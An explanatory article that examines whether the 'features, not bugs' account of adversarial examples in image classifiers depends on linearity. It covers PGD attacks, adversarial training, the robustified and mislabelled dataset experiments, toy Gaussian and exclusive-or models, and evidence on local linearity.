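# Do feature-based explanations of adversarial examples hold when features are not linearly separable?

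## What is the feature-based account of adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated set of allowed changes, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong even though the correct answer is still the same. Most research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture's pixel values and return a label such as "cat" or "truck". These are usually neural networks, which pass the pixel values through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training tunes the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, called parameters, on labelled examples. A well-trained network labels nearly all new photographs correctly, yet it can mislabel an altered copy that looks identical to a human. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with an example in which a network labels a picture of a panda correctly but mislabels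 an altered copy.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise from the data. In their account, photographs contain many patterns that predict the label, and some are so faint that a small change to the pixels reverses them. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use these faint patterns along with the rest, so an attacker can cause errors by reversing them.

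### Attacks and defences

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For each image, they chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that made the network output that label. For every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. Random noise did far less harm, even when it was much larger, so the direction of a change evidently matters more than its size. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 (where pixels run from 0 to 1) left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

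To compare attacks, researchers fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes must stay below ε, so the attacker may change some pixels more than others. Budgets are typically tiny. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed a network's answer on a photograph with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. Much of the evidence below uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Spread evenly over a photograph's 3,072 pixel values, that budget is about 0.009 per value, or a little over two of the 255 steps of brightness.

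The usual attacks run the machinery of training in reverse. Training adjusts the parameters θ so as to lower the loss L, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the pixels so as to raise it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇L, gives the direction in which each pixel should move. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step of full size, adding ε · sign(∇L) to the image, and called this the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent (PGD), now the standard attack, takes many small steps:

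x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) )

Here x(t) is the image after t steps, y is its correct label, and α is the step size. If a step takes the image outside the allowed region around the original, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest point inside. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer lowers the loss for that answer instead.

PGD is a local search, so it could in principle miss the worst perturbation. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at similar loss values. This suggests, but does not guarantee, that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Their best MNIST network kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps of PGD from one starting point, and only 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starting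 points. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attack and its budget.

The same paper gave adversarial training, the main defence, its usual form. The trainer looks for parameters that make the loss small even after the attacker has done the worst that the set S of allowed perturbations permits:

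minimise over θ: E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E denotes the average over the data. The trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, then updates the network on the perturbed images with their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 brightness steps out of 255, the trained network classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unmodified images after ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered accuracy on those images and gave only partial protection against the attack.

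Any explanation must also account for transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for a small network on MNIST, and a different network misclassified 20.3% of them. Larger random noise caused the second network no errors. Rates between other pairs of non-linear networks were lower, down to 2%, though the perturbations were the smallest that worked on the source model. Adversarial examples also transferred between networks whose training sets had no images in common. If they exploited accidents of one training run, it is hard to see why they would fool a separately trained network.

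### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as improbable "pockets" in the space of inputs, which random sampling seldom finds. Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simpler explanation. A linear model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight. With enough pixels, many invisible changes add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this on a linear model that distinguishes threes from sevens, whose error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

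Ilyas and colleagues thought the linear explanation was not enough. They pointed out that some adversarial examples lie where the network's response is not even approximately linear, and that less linear classifiers have not turned out more robust. The linear explanation also describes how a small change can have a large effect on the output, but not why the model has the weights it has. Their feature-based account is meant to explain this.

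In the feature-based account, a feature is any function f from inputs to real numbers. It need not match a unit inside a network or anything a person could name. How furry an image looks is a feature, and so is the brightness of one pixel. The definitions cover two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and assume each feature has been shifted and scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data.

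A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ greater than zero, if it correlates with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

With this scaling, the largest possible value is 1, which a feature reaches only if it equals the label on every input. Reversing the sign of a feature that correlates negatively with the label makes the feature useful.

A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, or robust for short, if some correlation γ greater than zero survives the worst allowed perturbation of every input. With Δ(x) for the set of perturbations that the attacker may apply to x, the condition is:

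E[ min over δ ∈ Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the robustness condition for every γ ≥ 0. The attacker can therefore push its average correlation with the label below zero, making it evidence for the wrong class.

Suppose one pixel is brighter than average by 0.01 in every picture of a cat and darker by 0.01 in every picture of a dog. After scaling, this feature equals the label, so its correlation with the label is 1, the highest possible usefulness. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 can swap the cat and dog values of this pixel, which changes the correlation to −1. An attacker with a budget of 0.005 can only reduce it to 0.5. The feature is therefore non-robust under the first budget and robust under the second. Whether a feature is robust depends on the data and on a set of perturbations that people choose,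 usually because the changes are invisible to them. For this reason, Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability a human-centred phenomenon.

In the formal model, the classifier computes a weighted sum of its features, and ordinary training gives weight to any feature that helps predict the label, robust or not. Adversarial training computes the loss on attacked inputs, where non-robust features point to the wrong label, so it discourages their use.

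The definition is broader than the idea behind it. Ilyas and colleagues note that a feature can meet it merely by combining a robust, useful signal with a fragile, useless one. They argue that their experiments rule out this case, because the networks could not have learned what they did from such combinations.

### The robustified dataset

Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter out non-robust features, since nobody can list all the features of a photograph, let alone delete the non-robust ones by hand. If this network relies only on robust features, then images that preserve what it responds to, and nothing else that correlates with the label, should contain only robust features. They built a training set of such images from CIFAR-10 as follows.

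1. Train a ResNet-50, a common image architecture, by adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. Take as its features the activations of the penultimate layer, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the label. Write g(x) for the activations that an image x produces.
3. For each training image x with label y, pick another training image at random, whatever its class. Adjust its pixels by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, until its activations come as close as possible to g(x).
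4. Store the resulting image with the label y.
5. Train a new network on the stored images in the ordinary way, without any attacks, and test it on the original test set.

The starting image is chosen at random so that its patterns have no connection with the label y, and learning them cannot help a network predict y. This holds only if the optimisation in the third step does not change any features outside the penultimate layer, which is a stated assumption of the method. As a control, the procedure was repeated with an ordinarily trained network as the filter. It was also tried with random noise instead of a photograph as the starting image.

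The paper gives these accuracies on the CIFAR-10 test set, with PGD attacks in the ℓ2 norm:

| Training of the tested network | Unmodified images | Under attack, ε = 0.25 | Under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original set | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original set | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on the robustified set (from photographs) | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
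| Ordinary, on the robustified set (from noise) | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Ordinary, on the control set (from photographs) | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on the control set (from noise) | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

The exact figures depend on the networks and attacks used in 2019, so the argument rests on the comparisons between rows. Ordinary training gave almost no robustness on the original images but considerable robustness on the robustified ones, though accuracy fell by about ten points. The control set, which differs only in the network used as the filter, gave none. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is partly a property of the dataset and is not inherent to ordinary training. Other architectures trained on these sets gave the same results, so the images do not simply encode the first network's parameters.

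Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps of PGD, lowered the new network's accuracy by no more than two points, so its robustness probably doesn't come from testing with a weak attack. But its accuracy of 21.85% at the larger budget is far below the 70.90% of the network that served as the filter. The authors attribute the gap partly to ordinary overfitting and partly to the difference between robustified and natural photographs. At a budget of 0.25, the new network had a robust accuracy of 77.33% on its training images, 62.49% on robustified versions of the test images, and about 48% on the test images themselves.

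### The mislabelled datasets

The network becomes more robust without certain features, but this doesn't show that those features are predictive, because they might be noise that the original network had overfitted. The other experiment tests whether they are predictive, starting with a network C trained in the ordinary way.

1. For each training image x with true label y, choose a target class t. In one version the choice is random. In another it follows a fixed rule, by which each class takes the label of the next one on the list: on CIFAR-10 every dog becomes a "frog", every frog a "horse".
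2. Run PGD on the image, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, until C classifies it as t.
3. Store the perturbed image with the label t.
4. Train a new network on the stored pairs in the ordinary way, and test it on the original, unmodified test images with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with wrong labels throughout. If adversarial perturbations exploited only quirks of C, a network trained on this set would learn to associate those quirks with the labels. Natural photographs of frogs do not contain the quirks, so the network would do no better than chance on the test set. If the perturbations instead insert patterns that real frogs share, the network should recognise real frogs. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), in which the same six authors answer comments on the paper, spells out this contrast.

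On CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, the network trained with random targets classified 63.3% of the test images correctly and the one trained under the fixed rule 43.7%, compared with 95.3% after training on the original set. The experiment was repeated with an ℓ2 budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, a selection of larger photographs grouped into nine kinds of animal. Accuracy was 87.9% for random targets, 64.4% for the fixed rule and 96.6% for the original set. These results may be weaker than they look, because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original ImageNet categories in the selection. If the test set has equal numbers of images per category, always answering "dog" would score about 58%. CIFAR-10 is the cleaner test because its classes are equal in size.

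The targets follow a fixed rule because random targets could let a network learn robust features from a training set that should contain none. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can shift by only 0.1. With random labels, the feature's correlation with the assigned label starts at zero, and the attack raises it to 0.1 by pushing each image slightly towards its target. A network could learn from this weak but consistent signal. If every cat is instead labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the correlation starts at −1 and the attack can raise it only to −0.9. A network that learned this feature would do worse on the test set, so any accuracy it achieves must come from other features.

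Two checks support this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues generated the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead of C, test accuracy fell to 25.2% for random targets and 5.8% for the fixed rule. The 25.2% is still well above guessing, which fits the loophole just described. They also scored the networks from the fixed-rule sets against the shifted labels, so that "frog" counted as the right answer for a dog. The network trained on perturbations from C agreed with the shifted labels on 16.2% of the test images and with the true labels on 43.7%. With perturbations from the adversarially trained network, agreement was 65.5% with the shifted labels and 5.8% with the true ones. The animal's visible shape reliably predicted the training label in both sets, but the network trained on perturbations from C relied more on the invisible patterns.

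*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* concludes from this that non-robust features are real patterns in the data, that they are enough for fairly accurate classification, and that networks use them even when robust features are available. According to Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, two outside researchers who had been sceptical, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, soon reproduced the fixed-rule result, each with his own code, and Nakkiran did so for ℓ∞ as well as ℓ2 attacks. The interpretation of these results is more contested, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in any general sense. The framework is still in use. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the random-target construction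 to medical data, and *Natural Jammers* (2026) asks whether non-robust features also mislead networks on unaltered photographs.

### Transfer, and what the account leaves open

The feature-based account offers an explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Non-robust features belong to the data, so two networks that learn from samples of the same data will probably come to rely on many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses such a feature for one network reverses it for the other. Ilyas and colleagues tested a consequence of this by making a fixed-rule set with a ResNet-50 and training five different architectures on it. They reasoned that an architecture that learns well from this set is good at picking up the features the ResNet-50 uses, so adversarial examples for the ResNet-50 should transfer to it more often. Transfer did rise with how well the architectures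 learned from the set. This result is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it, because five architectures are few and a general similarity to ResNet-50 might produce the same trend for other reasons.

Some older results also support this account. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of PGD, its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 50.0%. Perturbations made for an independently trained copy lowered it to 64.2% when that copy was also adversarially trained, but only to 86.0% when the copy had ordinary training. This is what one would expect if ordinary networks rely on non-robust features that the adversarially trained network has learned to ignore.

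*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* claims less about the causes of adversarial examples in general than its title suggests. The introduction calls vulnerability "a direct result" of sensitivity to features that generalise well, but a footnote on the next page adds that the findings do not rule out other causes. In their replies to comments on the paper, Engstrom and colleagues say they did not mean to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, since overfitting to a limited sample, for instance, can produce them too. Nor did they mean that the dataset alone is responsible, since a useful non-robust feature does harm only if a model learns it, and perhaps only certain architectures can. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit a blind spot of one trained model and no predictive pattern in the data. The experiments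 support the narrower claim that some adversarial examples, including those that standard attacks produce, work by reversing features that help to classify ordinary images, and that removing every bug from a model would not remove these examples.

Linearity is in question because the formal version of the account uses a classifier that takes a weighted sum of features, but the networks in the experiments compute highly non-linear functions of the pixels. The theorems also concern a simple case, two Gaussian clouds of data for which the best boundary is flat. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that robust and non-robust features are entangled. If they are, or if they predict the label only in combination, then classing each feature separately as robust or non-robust and adding them up may misdescribe what an attacker exploits.

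## Where does the account assume linearity?

In research on adversarial examples, "linear" can refer to at least five different claims. They are easy to confuse, and a result that refutes one may be irrelevant to the others.

| Claim | Meaning | Place in the feature-based account |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout | The classifier predicts the label from a weighted sum of features | Part of the definitions |
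| Linear separability in input space | A flat boundary through the space of inputs divides the classes | Only in toy models, and there only approximately |
| Independent alteration | Someone can change the non-robust features of an input and leave its robust ones as they were | An assumption of the experiments, and true of the toy models by construction |
| Features as directions | A network encodes each feature as a direction in activation space | Absent; the claim comes from research on what networks encode |
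| Local linearity | Around each input, the network's output changes almost in proportion to the perturbation | Absent; the claim belongs to an older explanation |

The linear readout is the only one of these that Ilyas and colleagues state as a definition. A classifier, in their framework, consists of a set F of features, a weight w for each feature and a constant b:

C(x) = sign( b + Σ w_f · f(x) ), with the sum running over every f in F

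For a trained network, the account defines F as the activations of the penultimate layer, because the last layer computes a weighted sum of them. The readout is therefore linear by design. The features can still be as non-linear in the pixels as the earlier layers make them, and so can the class boundary in image space.

The experiments assume more than the definitions do. The robustified dataset depends on the assumption that matching an image's penultimate activations to a target leaves every other feature unchanged. Toy models satisfy this assumption by construction, but photographs may not. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024), for example, every input consists of separate patches, each holding either a robust or a non-robust feature, so an attacker can swap one kind without changing the other.

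The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that features are directions in activation space. Any such direction defines a feature in the 2019 sense, since projecting the activations onto it gives a number for every image, but a function of the image need not correspond to any direction. Later work sometimes merges the two ideas. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes robust features as directions with a strong signal and non-robust features as directions with a weak one, and uses synthetic data with more weak features than strong ones. The paper calls this an approximation.

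### Two toy models with flat boundaries

The formal side of the account began with *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). In the paper's model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 coordinates. The first coordinate equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d coordinates is a Gaussian with variance 1 and a small mean η · y, so it is weakly correlated with the label.

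Suppose η = 2/√d and d = 10,000. Each weak coordinate then has a mean of 0.02 in the direction of the label and noise with a standard deviation of 1, and its sign matches the label only 50.8% of the time. Averaging all d of them leaves the mean at 2/√d but shrinks the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√d. The average therefore lies two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/√d, or 0.04 here, can shift every weak coordinate towards the wrong class. The average then lies two standard deviations on the wrong side, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. (Tsipras and colleagues set η at 3/√d or more, which gives over 99% before the attack and under 1% after it.)

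The first coordinate is always 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.04 cannot change its sign, and a classifier that uses it alone stays at 95% accuracy under this attack. But training for accuracy favors using the weak coordinates too, because the optimal combination of both kinds of evidence raises accuracy to 99.2%. Shifting the weak coordinates then reduces the combined classifier's accuracy to about 10%.

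Tsipras and colleagues prove that this conflict affects every classifier, linear or non-linear. If a classifier errs on a fraction δ of unmodified inputs, its robust accuracy against an attacker with a budget of at least 2η is at most δ · p/(1 − p). For p = 0.95, this bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. After the attack, the weak coordinates of an input labelled +1 have exactly the distribution that those of an input labelled −1 had before it, so no function of these coordinates can tell the two apart.

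Linearity enters this model through the choice of data. Given the label, the coordinates are independent, so the evidence from each adds up. The optimal rule is the sign of x₁ · ln(p/(1 − p)) + 2η · (x₂ + … + x_{d+1}), which is a weighted sum of the raw inputs. A non-linear classifier cannot improve on it, so the vulnerability in this model does not come from the linear readout.

Tsipras and colleagues also compared two ways of training a linear classifier on such data, with a somewhat larger η of at least 4/√d. Ordinary training gives over 99% accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives p for both. They saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that correlate weakly with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels below a certain correlation threshold. Ordinary training on only the better-correlated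 pixels also produced a robust classifier. This resembles the result of training on the robustified dataset, but only for classifiers that are linear in the pixels.

The 2019 paper replaces this model with two Gaussian clouds, one per class, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The best classifier is the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. When Σ is diagonal, each coordinate's weight is its mean divided by its variance. For two coordinates with means ±(1, 0.2) and variances 1 and 0.01, the weights are 1/1 = 1 and 0.2/0.01 = 20, so the boundary is the line x₁ + 20x₂ = 0.

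| Classifier | Error on unmodified inputs | ℓ2 distance from a class mean to the boundary | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates, best weights | 1.3% | 0.25 | 1.3% |
| First coordinate alone | 15.9% | 1 | 69.1% |

The second coordinate is more useful than the first, since its correlation with the label is 0.89 rather than 0.71. It is also non-robust at this budget, because a shift of only 0.2 brings a class mean to zero on that coordinate.

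Ilyas and colleagues describe the problem as a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. A step of 0.2 is two standard deviations along the second coordinate and a fifth of one along the first, but both steps count equally against the attacker's ℓ2 budget. They prove a version of this for an attacker who is penalized for the size of the change rather than held to a fixed limit: for a given total variance, the attack increases the loss least when all the variances are equal.

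They also work out what adversarial training does to the model. It learns the correct means but inflates each variance v to a larger value:

v_r = v/2 + 1/λ + √( v/λ + v²/4 )

Here λ is a number that falls as the budget grows, and the result holds for small budgets, under a slight relaxation of the problem. For example, if 1/λ is 0.1, the variance of 1 becomes 1.19 and the variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137. Adversarial training in this model therefore reduces the weight of the second, fragile coordinate from 20 times that of the first to 1.7 times, without discarding it. The distance from the class means to the boundary grows from 0.25 to 0.67, and the error on unmodified inputs rises from 1.3% to 9.2%.

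The boundary is flat only because the two clouds have the same covariance; otherwise the best boundary would be curved. The classes are not linearly separable in the strict sense in either toy model, since Gaussian clouds overlap and no boundary divides them without error. In an appendix, Ilyas and colleagues sketch one separable example, where ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile boundary even though another boundary is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The conflict between accuracy and robustness that Tsipras and colleagues prove is therefore a property of their data, and useful non-robust features can exist without it.

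Whether two classes are separable also depends on the space. Many researchers assume that natural images lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024) points out that two classes can be separable in the full input space but not within such a surface. The optimal classifier then depends on the dimensions that lead off the surface.

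### Exclusive-or and the limits of single features

Exclusive-or is the standard example of a task that no linear classifier can solve. The input has two coordinates, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is their product, y = x₁ · x₂, so one class has matching coordinates and the other has opposite ones. The four possible inputs are the corners of a square, with each class on one diagonal, so any straight line puts at least one corner on the wrong side.

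Under the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, neither coordinate is a useful feature. When x₁ is 1, the label is +1 half of the time, so x₁ has zero correlation with the label, and so does x₂. The product x₁ · x₂ is also a feature, because it is a function from inputs to real numbers. It equals the label on every input, so its usefulness is 1. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can shrink the magnitude of each coordinate from 1 to 0.5 but cannot change its sign. The product therefore keeps its sign and has a magnitude of at least 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25, so it is a robust feature under this budget.

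Multiplying only the signs of the two coordinates also solves the task, since it gives the same answer as the product on all four inputs, and this feature's usefulness stays at 1 under the same attack. A feature's robustness depends partly on its values at points where there are no data, and the labels do not determine those values.

The same construction works for any task. If some rule assigns the correct labels, that rule is itself a function of the input and so counts as a feature. A classifier can give it a weight of 1 and every other feature a weight of 0. Requiring a linear readout therefore restricts the account only once the set of features is fixed, as it is in the experiments, which use the penultimate layer. A task with no flat boundary in input space, such as exclusive-or, cannot by itself refute the account.

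The more serious restriction is that the definitions measure each feature's usefulness separately. In exclusive-or, neither raw coordinate counts as useful on its own, although the two together determine the label. The problem can also arise when the relationship is linear. Suppose one feature is the label plus random noise, and a second feature is the noise alone. The second has zero correlation with the label, but subtracting it from the first gives the label exactly.

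Ilyas and colleagues avoid this case by using a very simple loss, the negative of the correlation between the label and the weighted sum. The correlation of a sum is the sum of the correlations, each multiplied by its weight:

E[ y · Σ w_f · f(x) ] = Σ w_f · E[ y · f(x) ]

Under this loss, a feature with zero usefulness gets no weight, and training does distinguish features only by their usefulness. Under the logistic loss, which is closer to ordinary practice, training would give the pure-noise feature a negative weight because it cancels the noise in the other feature. The paper says that it uses the simple loss for convenience and that its model extends easily to practical losses. The definitions do extend to them, but the claim that training distinguishes features only by their usefulness does not.

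*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) extends the account by changing the loss but keeps the weighted sum of features. For losses that are linear in the features, it finds that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes entirely from the non-robust features. For a non-linear function of the same sum, it derives an upper limit on the trade-off that also depends only on the non-robust features. The analysis covers interactions between features only if someone adds them as separate features, like the product in exclusive-or.

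None of this directly affects the experimental results. The networks trained on mislabelled images could learn whatever non-linear functions of the pixels the task required, including interactions, and their test accuracy reflects all of these functions. The difficulty is in describing what the networks learned as a list of separate useful features.

### Useful non-robust features built from linear parts

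What a useful non-robust feature might look like was the subject of a comment by Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. He considered only linear features, f(x) = a · x / ‖a‖_Σ, where a is a direction in the space of inputs and ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of a · x over the data. For these, the usefulness that remains under attack has a simple formula:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖_* / ‖a‖_Σ

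The first term on the right is the feature's ordinary usefulness, and the second is the damage the attacker can do. Here ‖a‖_* is the length of a if the budget is in the ℓ2 norm, and the sum of the absolute values of its entries if the budget is in the ℓ∞ norm. The formula works because a given perturbation changes a linear feature by the same amount at every input, so the attacker does equal damage to every input.

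Non-linear features have no such formula. For budgets ε up to 1, the product in exclusive-or keeps a usefulness of (1 − ε)², or 1 − 2ε + ε². Estimating this from the gradient, which treats the feature as linear around each input, gives 1 − 2ε. At a budget of 0.5, the estimate is zero but the true value is 0.25.

Goh applied the linear formula to photographs of trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10. He used the singular vectors of the data as features. These are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The fine-grained, high-frequency features were both less useful and less robust. No single feature was clearly both useful and non-robust, but Goh found two ways to combine the singular vectors into features that were.

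One construction adds up many fragile features that are each almost useless. If the features are sufficiently uncorrelated, their errors cancel and the sum predicts the label well, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. Goh considered this construction the closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

Goh's other construction mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Suppose x₁ equals the label and x₂ is a coin flip, independent of the label, with values ±0.1. The mixture (x₁ + 10x₂)/√2 has a usefulness of 0.71, all of it from x₁. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can shift the mixture by 3.55, almost entirely through x₂, which pushes its correlation with the label far below zero. The mixture therefore meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature, although its fragile part predicts nothing. Goh called this a flaw in the definition and considered finding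 a better definition an open problem.

Ilyas and colleagues credit Goh with this construction in a remark on their framework, and they explain in their reply to him why they think the experiments exclude it. In the fixed-rule dataset, every dog is labeled "frog". An attack on such a mixture would change only the useless part, so the robust part would still indicate a dog. A network trained on the new labels would learn to associate the robust part with "frog" and would then misclassify real dogs. The actual network did far better than guessing on real photographs, so at least some of the features it learned must have a fragile part that is predictive. Goh agreed, to his surprise, that the fixed-rule experiment distinguishes the two constructions.

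The mixture also shows that, even when everything is linear, sorting features into robust and non-robust ones does not determine how robust their weighted sum will be. Its mirror image, (x₁ − 10x₂)/√2, is equally useful and equally fragile. If a classifier gives both the same weight, the coin flips cancel and the sum is a multiple of x₁, which keeps half of its usefulness under the same attack, so two non-robust features add up to a robust one. This happens because the attacker must choose a single perturbation for both features, and a perturbation that damages one helps the other. The sorting would determine the sum's robustness only if the attacker could alter each feature independently, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, where every coordinate has its own perturbation limit.

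### Is the network nearly linear around each input?

Local linearity is a claim about the trained network, not about features or data. Goodfellow and colleagues relied on it to explain adversarial examples as the combined effect of many tiny pixel changes. They pointed out that designers deliberately make networks behave linearly because this makes them easier to train. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), for instance, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. They noted that even sigmoid units, which are curved, usually operate in the middle of their range, where the curve is almost straight.

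Goodfellow and colleagues' main evidence was that a single step along the sign of the gradient is enough to fool a classifier. On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.25, a simple linear classifier erred on 99.9% of the altered images and a maxout network, which is built from linear pieces, erred on 89.4%. With a limit of 0.1, a convolutional maxout network erred on 87.15% of a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10. They also moved one digit along the attack direction and plotted the network's score for each class. The scores formed visibly straight segments, and the network's answers stayed wrong over a wide range of step sizes.

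Goodfellow and colleagues used the same idea to explain transfer. If networks trained on the same task all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, they should make similar mistakes. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The maxout network and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only near particular points, did so 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity did not account for all of the errors. The less linear RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the MNIST adversarial examples, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, against 97.6% for the maxout network. However, when they tried to build deeper models of this kind, the error was high even on the training set.

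An early objection was that linearity is not sufficient to produce adversarial examples. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin showed that one can construct linear models that are not sensitive to adversarial perturbations. They attributed adversarial examples to decision boundaries that tilt until they pass very close to the data. In the example of the two Gaussian clouds, the classifier that uses only the first coordinate is as linear as the one that uses both, but an attacker needs four times the budget to move a class mean to its boundary. The classifier that uses both coordinates is more accurate, but its boundary tilts sharply towards the data. Tanay and Griffin attributed this tilt to overfitting, whereas in the Gaussian model the tilted boundary is optimal even with unlimited data.

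Ilyas and colleagues also considered local linearity an insufficient explanation. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested whether networks are locally linear. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear inside each one. Their algorithm finds every point where a straight line between two inputs crosses from one region to another. For each test image, they drew one line to its fast-gradient adversarial example and another to a randomly perturbed copy at the same distance, then compared how many regions the two lines crossed per unit of length.

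The line from the image to the adversarial example crossed many regions, and more than the random line did. If the network were linear between the two, the line would have stayed within a single region. For ordinarily trained networks, on one of the two image datasets Sotoudeh and Thakur used, the median ratio of regions crossed by the first line to regions crossed by the random line was 1.36, though for a quarter of the images it was 0.99 or less. Crossing many regions would not matter if the slope stayed about the same in all of them, so they also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the line. The average difference was more than 250%. They concluded that the basic assumption of the linear explanation is false.

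This refutes a strict version of local linearity, in which the gradient at the image accurately predicts the network's output at the adversarial example. The attack doesn't require such an accurate prediction. Goodfellow and colleagues had pointed out that a perturbation only has to be large enough and have a positive dot product with the gradient. The loss can still increase even if the slope changes considerably along the way.

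More recent work separates the question by distance. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, distinguish three scales. Very close to an input, a ReLU network is exactly linear, and over long distances it is highly non-linear. The dispute concerns the intermediate scale, the typical distance to the nearest adversarial example. They call a network almost linear there if its gradient changes little compared with its own size:

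‖∇N(x) − ∇N(x + v)‖ is much smaller than ‖∇N(x)‖

Here N is the network's output and v is any step much shorter than √d, where d is the number of input coordinates. They prove a version of this for trained two-layer networks, but only when the activation function is smooth and the data lie in a flat subspace, and only for steps perpendicular to that subspace. Earlier theory places adversarial perturbations in those perpendicular directions.

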